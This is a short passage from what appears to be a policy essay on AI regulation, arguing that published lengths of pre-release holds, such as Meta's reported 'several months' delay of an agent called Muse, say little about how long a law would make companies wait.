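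These arguments are about whether companies will wait without a law, and none uses the length of a hold to estimate how long a law would make them wait. Such estimates are rare, and most published lengths would be a poor basis for one. Meta, for example, says it delayed Muse for "several months", but doesn't say when the agent would otherwise have been ready or how much of that time the tests took.
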